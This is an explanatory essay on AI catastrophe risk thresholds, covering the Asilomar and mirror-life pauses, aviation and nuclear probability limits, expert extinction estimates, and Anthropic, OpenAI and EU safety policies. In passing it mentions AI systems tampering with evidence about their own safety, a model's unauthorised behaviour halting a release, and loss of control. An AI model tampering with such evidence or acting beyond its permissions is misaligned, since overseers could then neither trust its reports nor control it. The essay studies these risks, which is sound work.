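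In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria able to live in the human gut might acquire resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. This would have threatened public health everywhere but probably not humanity's existence, and nobody estimated its probability. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety barriers for experiments suspected of being more dangerous, and not to do the most worrying ones. American officials issued formal rules in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety built up.

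The pause did little harm because it postponed the benefits without destroying them. Most of the work stopped for about seven months, and the first medicine from the new technique, human insulin made by bacteria, reached patients in 1982. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later regretted it as an overreaction. Other critics objected that the scientists had set their own agenda, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Defenders of the research also had an argument similar to the cosmic-ray one, that bacteria in nature have always picked up foreign DNA.

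No such argument exists for mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can take a left- or right-handed form, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same forms. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally kill bacteria. If it could feed itself outside the laboratory, it might spread around the world and cause fatal infections on a vast scale. The scientists expected making one to take at least another decade.

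They gave no probability and set no numerical threshold. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that doing so would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Kate Adamala, a co-author, had already given up her own work towards a mirror cell. Following this advice would mean giving up some benefits altogether. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and mirror bacteria could have produced them cheaply. Chemists can still make such molecules without a living cell, so the loss is limited. In 2025, researchers were still arguing about how early work towards a mirror cell should stop. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would help to produce these drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer.

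Both pauses came before anyone had been harmed. They were easier than a pause in AI would be, because relatively few laboratories were asked to give up experiments and no company yet depended on selling the results.

### Why AI is a harder case

Cosmic rays have produced collisions like those in the colliders countless times, but advanced AI has never occurred in nature. The nearest precedent for a new and more capable intelligence is the spread of humans, which went badly for many other large animals. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats the lack of objective probabilities as a difference of degree, since decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgement when doing nothing is itself a choice. That is a good reason not to wait for a precise number, but AI still lacks the kind of limit on the risk that made the colliders acceptable.

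Estimates of the risk from AI are also much higher. Kapusta knew of no professional physicist who was truly worried that a collider would end the world, whereas some of the people building AI put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent or more. The possibility of error raises a tiny estimate, but it can lower one of that size. Suppose a 10% estimate rests on an argument that has a 99% chance of being wrong, and that AI is perfectly safe if the argument is wrong. The risk is then 0.1%, or 8.2 million expected deaths among people now alive, compared with the 120 expected deaths over which Kent objected to a collider.

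AI's expected benefits are also larger, so putting a low value on avoiding extinction is dangerous. At Posner's figure of $600 trillion, a 1% chance of extinction counts as a $6 trillion loss, about a twentieth of annual world output. A technology that raised world output by 10% would make up for that within a year. The same method would therefore justify AI at a 1-in-100 risk, though it cast doubt on a physics experiment at 1 in 10 million. Valuing each of 8.2 billion lives at $7 million would raise the loss from that 1% chance to $574 trillion, or about five years of world output.

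## Probability ceilings as an alternative to weighing benefits

A probability ceiling forbids an activity if its chance of causing a given catastrophe is above a fixed limit, whatever the benefits. Kent was looking for such a limit when he compared colliders with radioactive waste. Net-benefit reasoning has no such limit, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite expected loss.

With extinction priced at $82 quadrillion, or $10 million a life, a technology with a 1% chance of killing everyone would pass a benefit-cost test if it were worth more than $820 trillion. It would fail a ceiling of 1 in a million however much it was worth. A ceiling can also be the less cautious rule. It would allow a trivial product with a 1-in-2-million chance of killing everyone, which a benefit-cost test would reject because the expected harm is $41 billion.

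### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and Dutch planning

Under American aviation guidance, failures that would stop an airliner from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one about every 20 years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives this example along with the British limits for nuclear power. British regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million.

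Many industries that use two limits like these weigh costs and benefits for risks that fall between them. Operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An operator couldn't refuse a $12 million precaution that would save one life on average just because a life is valued at $10 million.

Other limits apply to accidents that kill many people at once. Under a Dutch guideline, the yearly chance that an accident at one site kills *n* or more people should be at most

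10^−3 ÷ *n*^2

Dutch officials wrote a probability ceiling for filling stations that sell liquefied gas and later applied it to other sites with large stocks of dangerous chemicals. It limits accidents that kill 10 people to one in 100,000 years, those that kill 100 to one in 10 million years, and those that kill 1,000 to one in a billion years.

TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes a limit of this kind as having a base point, here 1 in 1,000, and a slope, here the exponent 2. An exponent of 1 would allow the same number of expected deaths from large accidents as from small ones, so the exponent of 2 builds in catastrophe aversion by allowing fewer from large accidents. In *Societal risk criteria*, the consultancy Risktec calls the Dutch limit so restrictive that its merits are open to question. Limits elsewhere vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues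 cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

### The Dutch formula with everyone at risk

If an accident could kill all 8.2 billion people, the Dutch formula gives a limit of

10^−3 ÷ (8.2 × 10^9)^2 ≈ 1.5 × 10^−23 a year

This limit is too extreme to use as a standard for AI. It allows one catastrophe in about five trillion times the age of the universe, while the risk of extinction from an asteroid is roughly 70 trillion times higher. Safety arguments contain mistakes too often for anyone to show that a new technology meets such a limit. The guideline was also meant for accidents at single sites, and this calculation extends it to a death toll millions of times larger.

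Even without the squaring, with an exponent of 1, the limit would be as low as about 1 in 8 trillion a year. A fairer comparison needs no extrapolation, because a risk of extinction is also a risk of death for each person. The British nuclear limits already set how large a risk of death an industrial plant may impose on one member of the public.

### Stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, about extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a world population below 5,000. Some heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, have also given figures in interviews and talks.

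| Who | Date | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% (median) |
| Surveyed researchers | 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% (median) |
| Surveyed researchers | 2023 | The same, because humans can't control AI, with no time limit | 10% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
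| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Amodei | 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10% to 25% |
| Musk | 2024 | AI ends humanity | 10% or 20% |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Amodei's 2023 figure included misuse of AI and conflict between nations, and a civilisation-scale disaster need not kill everyone. The survey answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet the researchers asked about it gave a median twice as high.

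A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year. This is five times the risk that British regulators consider unacceptable from a nuclear plant, and it would exceed the limit even if only a quarter of it were a risk of death rather than disempowerment. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, in the middle band, where operators have to keep reducing the risk. The comparison is rough, because the British limit applies to one plant and these estimates cover all AI. But the lowest estimate in the table is still about 50 times the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable.

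### The rules AI developers use

AI developers mostly set capability thresholds instead of probability ceilings. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer has to add safeguards. Testers can measure what a system can do much more easily than they can measure the chance of a disaster.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, worked like a ceiling. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3, in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) explains that total risk depends on every developer, and that if one company paused while others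 carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now uses net-benefit reasoning, publishing regular reports on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It still promises to delay if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has yet to match them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* therefore goes too far in reporting that the company would not stop work on a dangerous model once a rival had released a comparable one.

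*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by the person who led the policy's rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The blogger thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the original promise and that breaking it makes future coordination harder. Both points can be right. If a company may lift a ceiling when competition becomes intense, the ceiling gives the least protection when the pressure to take risks is greatest.

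Anthropic's position changed again in November 2026. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a stock-market filing dated 10 November treated the company's threshold for a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of progress as already reached. That threshold also defines a "highly capable" model, so the first promise to delay now depends mainly on whether Anthropic has a clear lead. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed training its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI for research on future models.

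KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as rejecting a general pause on the grounds that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. The first reason weighs benefits, and the second compares Anthropic with its rivals. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of probability ceiling, but a very high one, because a developer could believe safe AI is possible and still expect a large chance of failure.

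The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two main thresholds. Models at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, and models at the "Critical" level also needed them during development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Days later, it began releasing the model with its strongest cyber abilities restricted, so reaching the threshold led to safeguards rather than a ban.

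OpenAI has also held work back. It paused some training for two weeks in August, and in late September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, which is closer to weighing benefits against risks than to applying a probability ceiling.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to set criteria for acceptable risk and to go ahead only if their models meet them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, each company chooses how much risk it will accept but must set that level in advance, so it can't adjust the limit to suit a model that is ready for release.

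| Rule | Sets a ceiling? | Weighs benefits? | Compares with rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes, on capability without safeguards | Not in the pledge to pause | Only as a reason to revise the pledge |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Only if it leads, or if its rivals are also safe | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Yes, on capability without safeguards | Not in the threshold, but apparently in the GPT-6.1 decision | The 2025 version let OpenAI relax its rules if a rival released a risky system |
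| EU code | Yes, at a level each company chooses | Left to the company | Left to the company |

### The marginal-risk argument

A developer that compares its system with its rivals' is using marginal risk, the difference its system makes to a danger that exists anyway. This is often sensible, because if criminals can already get the same help from ten other systems, an eleventh may change little. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided developers state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

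The difficulty is choosing the baseline. A developer could compare a new system with a world without AI, with its own previous system or with whatever its competitors are about to release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use inconsistent baselines.

Suppose one release of a dangerous kind of AI creates a 9.4% chance of catastrophe, and each further release adds 0.2 percentage points. If five developers each release one system, the total risk is 10.2%. Each can truthfully say that, given the other four releases, its own added only 0.2 points. Together, these claims cover one point of risk, and nobody takes responsibility for the other 9.2. The catastrophe disappears from each developer's reasoning, much as it does in Tan's model of a race.

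The marginal-risk argument may still be correct for a developer that can't influence its rivals, and the total risk could even rise if the most careful company withdrew alone. But the argument can't establish that the total risk is acceptable. Anthropic partly recognises this. If it relies on marginal risk while the risk across the industry is high, it has to describe the competition and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and a separate trust must approve.

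The argument also depends on its prediction about what rivals will do. A few hours after Amodei's announcement in November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports. When the heads of two leading developers both ask for limits, it becomes harder for either to assume that the other will inevitably be reckless, though neither can speak for every other developer.

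### Can anyone measure the risk?

Aviation engineers check whether an airliner meets their limit by measuring how often its parts fail and combining the results, because observing the failure rate directly would take a billion hours. If two independent systems each fail once in about 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. This calculation no longer holds if one fault can disable both systems. Two copies of an AI model that check each other's work could easily share a fault, and a capable model might also tamper with the evidence. Anthropic's policy warns that the risk of tampering may force analysts to treat much of the key evidence about very advanced systems as suspect.

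Because there are few past incidents from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, Koessler and colleagues recommend using a probability ceiling mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose regulators allow AI to add at most a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an engineered pandemic. If ten groups a year try to start one, and each has a 1-in-10-million chance of success, a new system is allowed to add at most 1 in a million to each group's chance, making it eleven times as high. Testers can then look for the level of skill at which a system would give that much help.

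Every number in that example would be uncertain, but researchers could study how often people attempt such attacks and where they fail. They have no comparable record of attempts for a loss of control over AI. Anthropic states its conclusions about this danger in words. One headline claim in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. That phrase is too imprecise to compare with a limit of 1 in a million, or even 1 in 100.

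A ceiling also needs a unit. Aviation has a limit per flight-hour and nuclear power a limit per year of operation, but an AI limit could apply to a model, a company or the whole industry. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for each model would allow a total risk of about 1% from 100 models if their risks were independent.

### Who should set the limit?

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, because a limit involves judgements about the value of lives and future generations that a company has no special right to make. A company also has a financial interest in where the limit is set. In November 2026, eleven days before it announced its delay, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its first sale of shares to the public. The delay was costly, so commercial pressure isn't the only influence on the company's decisions, but the company both chose the standard and judged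 whether it had met it.

A company that has to fix its limit in advance, as the EU code requires, can't raise it later to suit a finished model, but it can still lower its estimate of the risk. To make that harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate separate steps on the way to a disaster, so that no single person controls the overall estimate. Amodei's November proposals would go further by having government agencies or licensed organisations test models and letting a regulator ban the release of any that was too dangerous.

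### Lives lost by refusing

Suppose regulators set a ceiling of 1 in a million on the probability that an AI system kills everyone, and a system that would save a million lives has a 2-in-a-million chance of doing so. Applying the ceiling would avoid 16,400 expected deaths among people now alive but forgo the million lives the system would save.

Regulators can allow for benefits when they choose the ceiling. American nuclear regulators compared their industry with coal, the competing source of electricity, and Jones's cut-offs are in effect ceilings calculated from the benefits of AI. The benefits then affect the limit but not each later decision, so a company can't win approval by exaggerating what its latest product will do. But regulators will sometimes refuse a product whose benefits really are exceptional.

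A ceiling may only delay a technology, because developers can make it safer and try again. In the example with a 20% initial risk that falls by a fifth each year, they would reach a ceiling of 1% after about 13 years and a ceiling of 1 in a million after about 55. The roughly 41 extra years would remove almost one percentage point of extinction risk, or about 82 million expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive. At today's rate, about 2.5 billion people would die during those years, though even a safe AI might not have saved most of them.

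Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival might accept those deaths, but the stricter ceiling could also make extinction more likely. With an illustrative background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting 41 more years would add about four percentage points of extinction risk from other causes while removing one from AI. A ceiling on extinction risk from all sources would avoid this mistake, but regulators would then have to weigh the danger from AI against the dangers it might prevent.
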